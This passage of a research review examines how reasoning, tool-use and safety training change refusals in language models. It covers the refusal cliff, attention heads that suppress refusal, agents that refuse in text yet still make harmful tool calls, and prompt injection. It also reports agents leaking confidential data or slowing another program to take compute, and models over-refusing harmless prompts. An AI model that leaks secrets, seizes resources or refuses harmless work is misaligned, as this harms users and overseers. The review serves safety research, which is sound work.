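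Both studies leave some room for reasoning to affect the outcome, even when that outcome is predictable. Ri and colleagues averaged over many prompts, most of which may have been clear-cut for the model, while *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* deliberately focused on prompts where the chain of thought made a difference. Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of the prompts that Ri and colleagues tested. With thinking on, three of the four models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

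### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the failure at the opposite end of the chain of thought. They trained a probe to tell refusals from normal answers, using the activations in the model's last layer at the end of each response. If *h*_j is the activation at token *j*, the probe's refusal score is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{\top} h_j + b)$$

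where *W* and *b* are learned and σ converts the result to a probability. Training took only 256 examples, and the probe was more than 95% accurate on new ones. Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought.

In several models with poor safety records, including some of R1's distilled models, the refusal score for harmful requests rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the chain of thought before the answer begins. This drop is called the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop there. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often, as the override hypothesis predicts.

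Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They fed each head's output at the cliff into the probe separately and found that a few pushed strongly against refusal. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10% in the poorly aligned models. For comparison, two of R1's small distilled models had fulfilled 31% and 32% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench without any intervention. The poorly aligned models evidently hadn't lost the ability to refuse. But the disabled heads may have other functions, and the researchers warn that disabling heads can damage unrelated abilities and that disabling too many can make the output collapse.

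The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to detect harmful topics as well as an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusals all came from harmful requests, and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. Weng and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They could detect harmfulness throughout the chain of thought, but the push towards refusal words stayed weak until the start of the answer, where it jumped. The models with a cliff may therefore have recognised the harm all along and failed to turn that recognition into a refusal when the answer began, rather than dropping an earlier, firm intention to refuse.

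### Shared neurons and the case for forgetting

Yan and colleagues make the most detailed case that forgetting explains this compliance. They fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems and counted an answer to a harmful request as misaligned if it scored at least 3 out of 5. Training on problems with worked reasoning raised the misalignment rate by 5.27 points on average. When they instead trained the models to copy text from the same problems, the rate fell by only 0.05 points, so exposure to mathematical language wasn't enough to weaken refusals.

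The style of reasoning in the training data also affected misalignment. Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite one set of chains of thought in two ways, one with mental shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess or following only part of the instructions, and one without them. Training on the version with shortcuts raised misalignment by an average of 12.9 points in the four dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), while training on the other version lowered it by 2.9. The two versions were of similar length, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase.

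To find neurons involved in refusing, they then compared activations on harmful requests with activations on lightly reworded versions that the model was sure to refuse, and picked out the neurons that responded most strongly to the rewording. Switching these neurons off raised the misalignment rate by 13.3 points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Switching off the refusal neurons also cut accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the random neurons. Refusing and mathematical reasoning therefore seem to share some neurons, so training that adjusts them for mathematics could damage refusals.

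To test this, Yan and colleagues tracked two changes during training: how much the neurons' activations fell on harmful requests (δ_safe) and how much they rose on mathematics (δ_math). They combined them into a score that is high only when both changes are large:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, this score correlated closely with the rise in misalignment (0.89), but the correlation averaged 0.65 over four models and was only 0.30 in one of them. Correlations within a single training run are also easy to get, because many things change steadily during training. The switching-off experiment is stronger evidence that the two abilities overlap.

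In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples and tested recognition and refusal of harmful requests separately, before and after training. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. A probe for harmful prompts stayed 98% accurate, but a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training impaired the models' ability to refuse harmful requests but left their ability to recognise them intact.

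This looks like forgetting, although the fine-tuned models still left about three-quarters or more of the harmful requests unfulfilled. The second probe may have failed because the decision had become harder to read or had moved into the chain of thought. Two 14B training runs and two models from other families didn't show the same combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning, so shared neurons don't always lead to forgetting.

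### Refusals that cover only the start of an answer

A chat model that doesn't reason starts to refuse or comply at its first word, with "Sorry" or "Sure". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes earlier research showing that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. After reasoning training, a chain of thought takes up that position. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the 7B and 8B models distilled from R1 nearly always began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

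Yang and colleagues also compared refusal-related activations in R1's distilled models with those in chat models of the same families. The two were fairly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt, but the distilled models' refusal signal fell sharply at the first generated token. Part of this drop may reflect the difference between starting a refusal and writing "Okay". But starting the chain of thought with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut attack success from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. This suggests that a model can have a usable tendency to refuse but not act on it because of how its response begins. It isn't evidence that the models lost refusals they once had, because DeepSeek trained both from base versions.

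Safety examples that contain only short, direct refusals don't show a model how to refuse after it has written several hundred words of plausible excuses for complying, as happens in self-jailbreaking. The refusal cliff means that safety training also needs to cover the end of the chain of thought, because a model can recognise harm throughout its reasoning and still begin a compliant answer. For distilled models, the opening sentence may matter more than either, and student models can pick up their teacher's patterns there. Because of the shared neurons that Yan and colleagues found, even safety tuning that covered the whole chain of thought might not last if the developer later trained the same neurons on mathematics.

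## What happens to refusals when tool use is trained after safety tuning?

Training a chat model to use tools often makes it refuse fewer harmful tasks, even when all the training tasks are harmless. The clearest before-and-after evidence is from imitation learning, where fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks lowered refusals in all five models tested. Reinforcement learning for web search left refusals intact in ordinary use but made them fragile. Many other studies find that models refuse less when they have tools, but most compare the same weights with and without tools, so they can't show whether the order of training matters.

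### Why a refusal in chat may not stop a tool call

A chat model does harm through the text it writes, and it can write a refusal instead. An agent can also do harm with a function call, or with several calls that each look ordinary, such as finding someone's address, drafting a message and sending it. Refusal examples written for chat contain no function calls and no results that arrive partway through a task, so they don't teach the model when to withhold a call.

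A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still call a tool for it in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web address. Individual models called the tool for 8% to 90% of the requests. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of those calls in the same turn.

Counting only the calls can be misleading too, because a model may give a harmful answer from memory. The study therefore splits the total into two parts:

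$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it gave a harmful response to 67.2% of them, mostly without using the tool.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside five models. In four of them, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal fixed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so having tools evidently changes more than the signal's strength. Most of those fixes came from the model making no call at all rather than a safe one.

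### Models with tools merely switched on

The broadest comparison of this kind covers models that process both images and text. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on three sets of harmful requests, with and without four tools: zooming, tagging objects, reading text in images and running code. With tools available, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. Every model got worse, by between 2.3 points (GPT-5.4) and 12.6 points (GLM-5V-Turbo). Claude Opus 4.6 refused most reliably without tools, but its failure rate still rose from 13.6% to 18.1% with them.

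The tools' output seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate was almost the same (34.2%, against 34.0% with the real tool). They suggest that the harmful request has less influence on the model as tool results accumulate. Failures did become more common with each additional call, but the causation could also run the other way, since a model that is going to refuse is less likely to call tools. More convincingly, repeating the original request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average.

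Instructions also affect refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmful agent tasks fell when tools became available and fell further when the prompt told the model to use them. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, rewording the system prompt shifted tool-call safety by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. Even with the prompt that stressed safety, models refused in text but still attempted the forbidden call in 219 cases.

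These results all fit a coverage gap, but they are not evidence of erosion, because nobody trained the models between the two measurements. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding a search tool both with and without further training. Giving a chat model the tool raised its rate of harmful answers to as much as twice the original, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions raised it to as much as three times the original. Training therefore added to an existing problem. But both multiples are maximums and may come from different models or test sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much training added.

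### Learning to browse and code by imitation

Hahm, Min and colleagues (*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, 2025) compared safety-tuned chat models before and after supervised fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks. They trained three open models to navigate websites and, separately, to solve problems by writing and running code. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the coding data. Each run made one pass through its data.

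To test web safety, they built WebDojo, a set of simulated websites where an agent can buy illegal goods, post abuse or upload stolen files. They evaluated the agents on 63 harmful tasks in WebDojo. For code, they used 2,085 tasks from RedCode-Exec that involve writing risky programs, such as one that deletes a system file.

| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Risky code tasks completed | Risky code tasks refused |
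|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | – | – | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The completion figures, which look the worst, reflect skill as well as willingness. After training, Qwen completed 36 of the 63 harmful web tasks, up from 9, but it also refused 8, up from 2, so it had not obviously become more willing to do harm. Before training it was bad at using websites, and completed only 3% of the harmless tasks in a separate test, WebArena-Lite. GLM shows the same pattern. Llama's refusals fell by 15, from 20 to 5, but it completed 24 more harmful tasks than before, so greater skill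 must explain some of the increase.

Refusal rates are better evidence of erosion. They fell in all five models on code tasks, though only slightly in GPT-4o-mini, and in one of three models on web tasks. Web refusal rates started low, possibly in part because the prompt tells the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand", so they had little room to fall.

Every model Hahm and colleagues trained started as a safety-tuned chat model, so the training did remove refusals that were there before. It is less clear that tool use caused the loss. Qi and colleagues had already weakened refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and Hahm and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of non-agent data.

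*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar loss in agents that train on data they generate themselves. After this training, a computer-use agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused. It also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

### Repairing refusals with a chosen opening

Before training, Llama's refusals on WebDojo all started with "I cannot". After training, its most probable first words began the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model to open every response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

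They therefore automated the search for a better opening. In each round, GPT-4o proposes several candidate sentences, and the agent attempts a small set of tasks with each one. A candidate's score is the share of harmless tasks the agent doesn't refuse plus the share of harmful tasks it refuses. Once a candidate has scored well enough, GPT-4o receives the best ones and proposes new ones. After the last round, the researchers keep the sentence with the highest score. The winning sentences are ordinary statements of intent, such as a promise to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones.

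With these openings, refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points in each. The Llama web agent then refused 79.4% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%, both better than before the agent training. The repair was less complete on code, where Llama still failed to refuse 64% of the risky tasks and Qwen 70%.

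An opening sentence can't restore what training has deleted from the weights, so the agents must have kept a usable tendency to refuse. This agrees with the evidence for override in reasoning models. The repair is limited, though, because anyone who runs an open model can leave the sentence out.

### Reinforcement learning for search

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied the case closest to RLVR. They trained safety-tuned Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference and whether the output had the right format. The questions were harmless, and the reward did not measure safety.

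A judge then scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 100, with higher scores for firmer refusals. In ordinary use, the trained models scored within a point of their starting checkpoints (92.5 and 91.8 for Qwen, 97.1 and 96.2 for Llama). This is roughly what Cho and colleagues' theorem predicts for a reward unrelated to safety. The trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. When asked about laundering money, for example, the Qwen model searched for the legal consequences.

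The refusals were fragile, however. A simple stress test made the starting models less safe, and safety dropped much more in the trained models. The trained models also tended to follow one harmful search with several more. The largest drop in search-query safety was about 69%. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* gives larger maximums, including 82.4% for search queries, and reports damage after as few as 50 training steps. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, but safety fell in both model families, at all four sizes and with two reinforcement learning algorithms.

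Yang and colleagues think the reward caused the damage. Queries that closely follow the user's question tend to find the right answer, so training reinforces writing such queries, and the model carries this over to harmful questions. The theorem can't describe this carryover because it treats each prompt separately. A test of ordinary refusals would also have missed the damage.

Results in ordinary use were also mixed. With web search, the trained Llama model wrote harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases, despite its high refusal score. Zhan and colleagues found more harmful answers after similar training, even without a stress test. The studies may disagree because they used different requests and judges, but the finding that refusals survive in ordinary use needs to be replicated.

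To prevent the damage, the researchers added a penalty to the reward. First they compared the starting model's activations on safe and harmful searches and extracted a direction that separates the two. During training, a frozen copy of the starting model reads each attempt up to the point where a search begins. If *h* is the copy's activation there and *d* is the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

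$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\; h \cdot d)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training questions are still all harmless, but about one query in ten falls slightly on the harmful side, which gives the penalty something to act on. Search safety returned to the level of the starting models within 200 steps, with little loss of accuracy on questions. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. The method does need harmful requests to find the direction in the first place, and Yang and colleagues checked it only against the stress test that had revealed the problem.

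Reinforcement learning may do less damage when the earlier safety training already includes tool use. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The SFT data mixed ordinary tasks with refusals of harmful goals and with tasks where the agent meets a hazard, such as a fake website, avoids it and finishes the job. GRPO was then applied to ordinary tasks alone. Success on those tasks rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of risky tasks in which the agent avoided causing harm fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. An agent that fails a risky task also counts as avoiding harm, so part of the fall could come from greater skill. The study covers one model with a modest gain in ability, but it is encouraging evidence that safety training can last through a later tool-use stage.

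### Harmless tool data and leaked secrets

Tool training can affect safe behaviour other than refusing requests. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent completing harmless tasks. The records contained only instructions, tool calls and results, with no written reasoning. In a simulated workplace, the fine-tuned model leaked confidential information in 15.5% of 1,000 runs, compared with 4.6% before training.

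The rate varied with the source of the records. It was 15.5% with records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% with records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same tasks, and 7.3% with ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset. If learning to call tools were the main cause, the three results would probably be closer together.

Dixit also trained the model on records of the agent doing harmful things, such as slowing down another program to free up computing power for itself. Leaking rose to 24.9%. Deleting all the harmful steps from the records before training only lowered it to 24.6%, so developers can't assume that tool data is safe just because every action in it looks harmless.

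These are before-and-after comparisons, but Dixit used SFT as a stand-in for reinforcement learning and can't say whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. All 1,000 runs used the same prompt, and a different scenario might give a different rate. None of the leaks came at a user's request, so the result concerns how an agent behaves on its own rather than the erosion of refusals.

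### Whether chat refusals carry over to calls

If refusals learned in conversation reliably extended to tool calls, developers wouldn't need separate safety examples for tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested whether they extend in a fine-tuning pilot that taught seven models plain-text refusals, without any tool calls, and then gave them harmful requests that were not in the training data.

In the three models with clear results, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. So text refusals can carry over to tool calls, but not completely. About half of the harmful requests still led to a call in Llama-3.1-8B, and more than a quarter did in the other two.

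The other four runs are hard to interpret because training damaged tool use. Llama-3.2-3B called the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling it for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of calls. A model that no longer uses its tools will also make fewer harmful calls, so a drop in harmful calls is little evidence of refusal. Each model was trained only once, with the same settings for all, so better settings might have prevented the damage in some of them.

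How well refusals carry over to tool use may depend on which part of a request the model treats as a warning sign. The same study rewrote 147 of its requests to neutralise either the harmful topic or the requested action. Changing the action altered the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for changing the topic. Refusal examples that vary the action but keep the topic fixed might therefore be especially useful for tool use, though nobody has tested this.

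Prompting is an easier option, but a weak one. Adding a safety warning to the system prompt, making the tool's description more restrictive, or doing both reduced the rate of harmful calls by an average of 14.2 percentage points. With both in place, between 6% and 72% of harmful requests still led to a tool call.

### Making refusal one of the agent's actions

The more direct approach is to train on tool tasks in which refusing is sometimes correct. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MOSAIC, applied to three open models that had already been post-trained.

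At each step, the agent writes a plan, then decides whether the step needs a safety check. The check is a separate block of text in which the agent considers possible harm, changes to permissions, actions that can't be undone and anything suspicious in the latest tool results. The agent then calls a tool, gives its answer or calls a refusal tool, which takes a written reason and ends the task.

The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 harmful, harmless and mixed tasks in simulated environments. For each task, the agent makes four attempts. GPT-4o compares them in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one, with instructions to prefer an immediate refusal for harmful tasks and to prefer helping in borderline cases. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so its score lies between 0 and 3. The full reward is

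$$R = r_{\text{judge}} + r_{\text{format}} - \max\left(0,\; \frac{L - 400}{400}\right)$$

where *r*_format is up to 2 points for well-formed output and *L* is the number of tokens in a turn. GRPO then reinforces the better attempts. A mathematics checker would give a refusal and a harmful call the same zero, but here the refusal wins the comparison. Pairwise judging also separates an agent that refuses at once from one that stops only after several harmful calls. When the researchers had the judge assess each attempt by itself, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model refused 79% of harmful tasks on a separate test, AgentHarm, compared with 87% under pairwise judging.

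MOSAIC's effect depended on how the model behaved before training. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks from 74% to 87% and cut the average harm score from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 initially refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training reduced that to 19%, but also lowered its refusals of harmful tasks from 94% to 88%.

To test whether the separate check matters, Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had the refusal tool but a general planning block instead of the check. It refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 74% for the model before this training. Its harm score was only slightly worse than with the check (0.12 against 0.09). But it also scored lower on the harmless tasks it attempted (0.42 against 0.61), so it probably failed at many of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse.

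The check gave mixed results against prompt injection, the kind of attack that CAISI used to hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. Malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 42% of the time with the check and 49% without it. Those hidden in a tool's output succeeded 33% of the time with the check and 24% without it, although Agarwal and colleagues write that removing the check made both attacks more successful. Not every model needs the check to refuse harmful tasks. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a check on only 0.1% of its turns in AgentHarm and still refused 89% of the harmful tasks.

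## Can safety training after the reasoning stage restore refusals, and at what cost?

Safety training after the reasoning stage can quickly restore refusals of direct harmful requests. In two studies, it took a thousand examples and less than an hour. One of them found that this training could halve a model's reasoning accuracy, but gentler training on better-matched examples brings the loss close to zero. Over-refusal is harder to avoid, and the new refusals only partly extend to requests whose harmful aim the model must piece together.

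### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three released reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Their main model was s1.1-32B, and they also tested the Qwen chat model it started from. To measure safety, they had a classifier judge each checkpoint's answers to 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. They measured reasoning with two sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

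| Checkpoint (%) | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| Then short refusals | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it, leaving the repaired model about 8 points below the original chat model. Training on refusals that included reasoning lowered accuracy by about 7 points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

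The short refusals came from DirectRefusal, a dataset built for the study. Every example has the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. The reasoned refusals came from SafeChain, an existing dataset whose chains of thought are long and vary with the request. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The chain of thought covers why someone might want them, the relevant law and who could be hurt, and a refusal follows.

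The table probably overstates how much safer short refusals make a model. DirectRefusal's training questions and the test questions both came from BeaverTails, while SafeChain's training questions came from a different collection. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal. One of their example "harmful" questions asks for a Spanish swear word, and the model trained on short refusals declined to answer it.

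Training on reasoned refusals had less consistent effects on the other two models. R1's distilled 32B model lost only 1 point on GPQA, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, with a harmful answer rate of 29.5% before the training and 30.5% after. With short refusals, both models lost about 15 points on GPQA, and their harmful answer rates fell to 6.3% for the R1 model and 1.2% for LIMO-32B.

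### Why short refusals cost more

Each DirectRefusal example teaches the model to end its chain of thought after one sentence. Training for five passes over 1,000 of these examples, with no harmless requests mixed in, may have taught the model to stop reasoning about anything. A reasoning model that doesn't reason should perform roughly like a chat model, and this one did on AIME and GPQA. Huang and colleagues don't report how long the model's chains of thought were on mathematics, so this explanation is a guess, but two other experiments support it.

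Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained the 8B model distilled from R1 on refusals and harmless examples, all with chains of thought. They then repeated the training with the chains of thought removed from the refusals only. Average reasoning accuracy was 67.6% with chains of thought in the refusals and 64.1% without them, and removing them also made the model less safe. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt the model's reasoning habits.

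*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison, training R1's distilled 7B and 8B models either on its own dataset or on ordinary GPT-3.5 answers to the same 40,000 requests. The 7B model gave safe responses on StrongREJECT 95.2% of the time after training on the GPT-3.5 answers, compared with 53.4% after training on the SafeChain dataset. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell from 39.3% to 14.5% with the GPT-3.5 answers and was unchanged with SafeChain. Scores on two easier coding tests rose with both datasets.

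### Repairs with little measured cost

Three other projects report that safety training barely affects reasoning. Their settings differ from those in *Safety Tax* in several ways at once.

| Repair | Source of the refusals | Examples | Passes | Learning rate | Change in average reasoning score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | Older refusals plus one fixed thought | 1,000 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −30.9 |
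| SafeChain subset (Huang and colleagues) | R1's distilled 70B model | 1,000 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −7.1 |
| SafeChain (Jiang and colleagues) | R1's distilled 70B model | 40,000 | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +4.6 and +5.8 |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −3.0 to +1.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 15,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.1 to +2.4 |

(The last column averages each project's own benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little. The first two rows are for s1.1-32B and the rest for R1's distilled models.)

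To build the *STAR-1* dataset, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. They gave each one to DeepSeek-R1 with a written policy on that kind of harm. GPT-4o then scored the responses for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a range of harms and sources.

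Training on these examples raised the share of safe responses, averaged over four benchmarks, from 45.4% to 93.3% in R1's distilled 7B model and from 68.4% to 96.1% in the 32B model. DeepSeek made all five models in the study from versions without chat tuning, so these gains aren't strictly a restoration. Of the results so far, only those for models like s1.1-32B show safety training recovering refusals that reasoning training had eroded.

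In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They first tried giving R1 written policies, but it sometimes justified an unsafe request by assigning it to a less restricted category. They then chose requests that clearly deserved refusal, told R1 to refuse when it detected an obvious risk, and kept 15,000 of the refusals. The models trained on these refusals scored zero for harmfulness on StrongREJECT when the prompts contained no jailbreak.

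The claim that RealSafe-R1 preserves reasoning depends partly on what counts as reasoning. The reported average includes TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which all five models improved by 3 to 8 points. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points for four of the models and rose by 1.2 for the 14B model. LiveCodeBench scores fell for all five models. These losses are small, far below 31 points.

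The larger drawback of RealSafe-R1 was over-refusal. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and RealSafe's 7B model refused 88.8% of them outright, compared with 8.4% before safety training. The 32B model's rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. The researchers call the increase slight, which is hard to accept for the smaller models. None of the 15,000 training examples showed the model answering a harmless request. Math and science benchmarks can't reveal this problem because their questions don't sound dangerous.

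Wang and colleagues also found over-refusal, and partly fixed it by adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models didn't refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. More than half of SafeChain's examples are harmless requests, which may help explain why it causes little over-refusal.

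The number of examples doesn't seem to matter much. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues on the 7B model, training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples gave a safety score of 67.1%, and training on all 40,000 gave 70.6%. Both scores are well below the 93.3% from STAR-1. SafeChain's selection rule may partly explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the dataset contains few of the requests on which the model most needs training.

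The learning rate is a more plausible reason for the difference in lost accuracy, since Huang and colleagues used one five to ten times as high as the others did. But it can't be the only reason, because s1.1-32B lost 7 points on GPQA and R1's distilled model lost 1 after training at the same high rate on the same SafeChain examples. SafeChain came from another model in R1's family, and Huang and colleagues suggest that refusals do less damage when they are close to what the model would write itself.

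### Refusals in the model's own words

Lee and colleagues developed this idea into a method called ThinkSafe, in which the model writes its own training data. Their argument for it uses the KL divergence. Let *p* be the model's distribution over responses to a request, and α the probability that a response passes a safety filter. Removing the unsafe responses and rescaling the rest gives *p*⁺ = *p*/α. For any distribution *r* that contains only safe responses,

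$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^{+}(y)} = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the change needed to make the model give only safe responses, and it is the same whoever writes them. The second term is zero only when *r* equals *p*⁺, so training on the model's own safe responses requires the least change.

It is hard to get enough safe responses from the model. If it responds safely to a harmful request 5% of the time, 19 of every 20 attempts can't be used for training. ThinkSafe therefore puts an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and to refuse it. A classifier removes any responses that are still unsafe, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. For harmless requests, it trains on its ordinary responses.

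Because the instruction changes what the model writes, its refusals no longer match *p*⁺ exactly. Lee and colleagues show that these refusals still require less change on average than a teacher's responses if the instruction distorts the distribution less than using a teacher would. They also caution that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better benchmark scores.

They compared ThinkSafe with the earlier datasets on seven models, including these two:

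| Training data | Qwen3-8B: harmful / over-refusal / reasoning (%) | R1's distilled 8B: harmful / over-refusal / reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 / 0.4 / 76.1 | 52.0 / 0.4 / 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1 / 37.6 / 78.0 | 21.9 / 50.0 / 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 38.9 / 1.2 / 78.7 | 44.4 / 1.6 / 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 18.3 / 6.8 / 78.6 | 14.1 / 12.0 / 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 / 1.2 / 78.4 | 24.9 / 1.6 / 67.6 |

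(The harmful figure averages three sets of harmful requests. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused.)

ThinkSafe worked much better on Qwen3 than on R1's distilled models. This fits Lee and colleagues' caveat that the method assumes the model still knows how to refuse from earlier safety tuning. R1's distilled 8B model lacked that tuning. STAR-1 made that model safer than ThinkSafe did, but with more over-refusal and a larger loss of reasoning ability. Data a model writes itself therefore seems better suited to restoring weakened refusals than to teaching refusals the model never learned.

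The comparison is unfair to STAR-1, however. Lee and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After LoRA training on STAR-1, R1's distilled 7B model gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 1% when Wang and colleagues trained all the weights. ThinkSafe also used SafeChain's prompt set, which is much larger than STAR-1's. The apparent gains in Qwen3-8B's reasoning also call for caution. Even DirectRefusal raised its GPQA score by almost 9 points, which suggests the starting score was unusually low.

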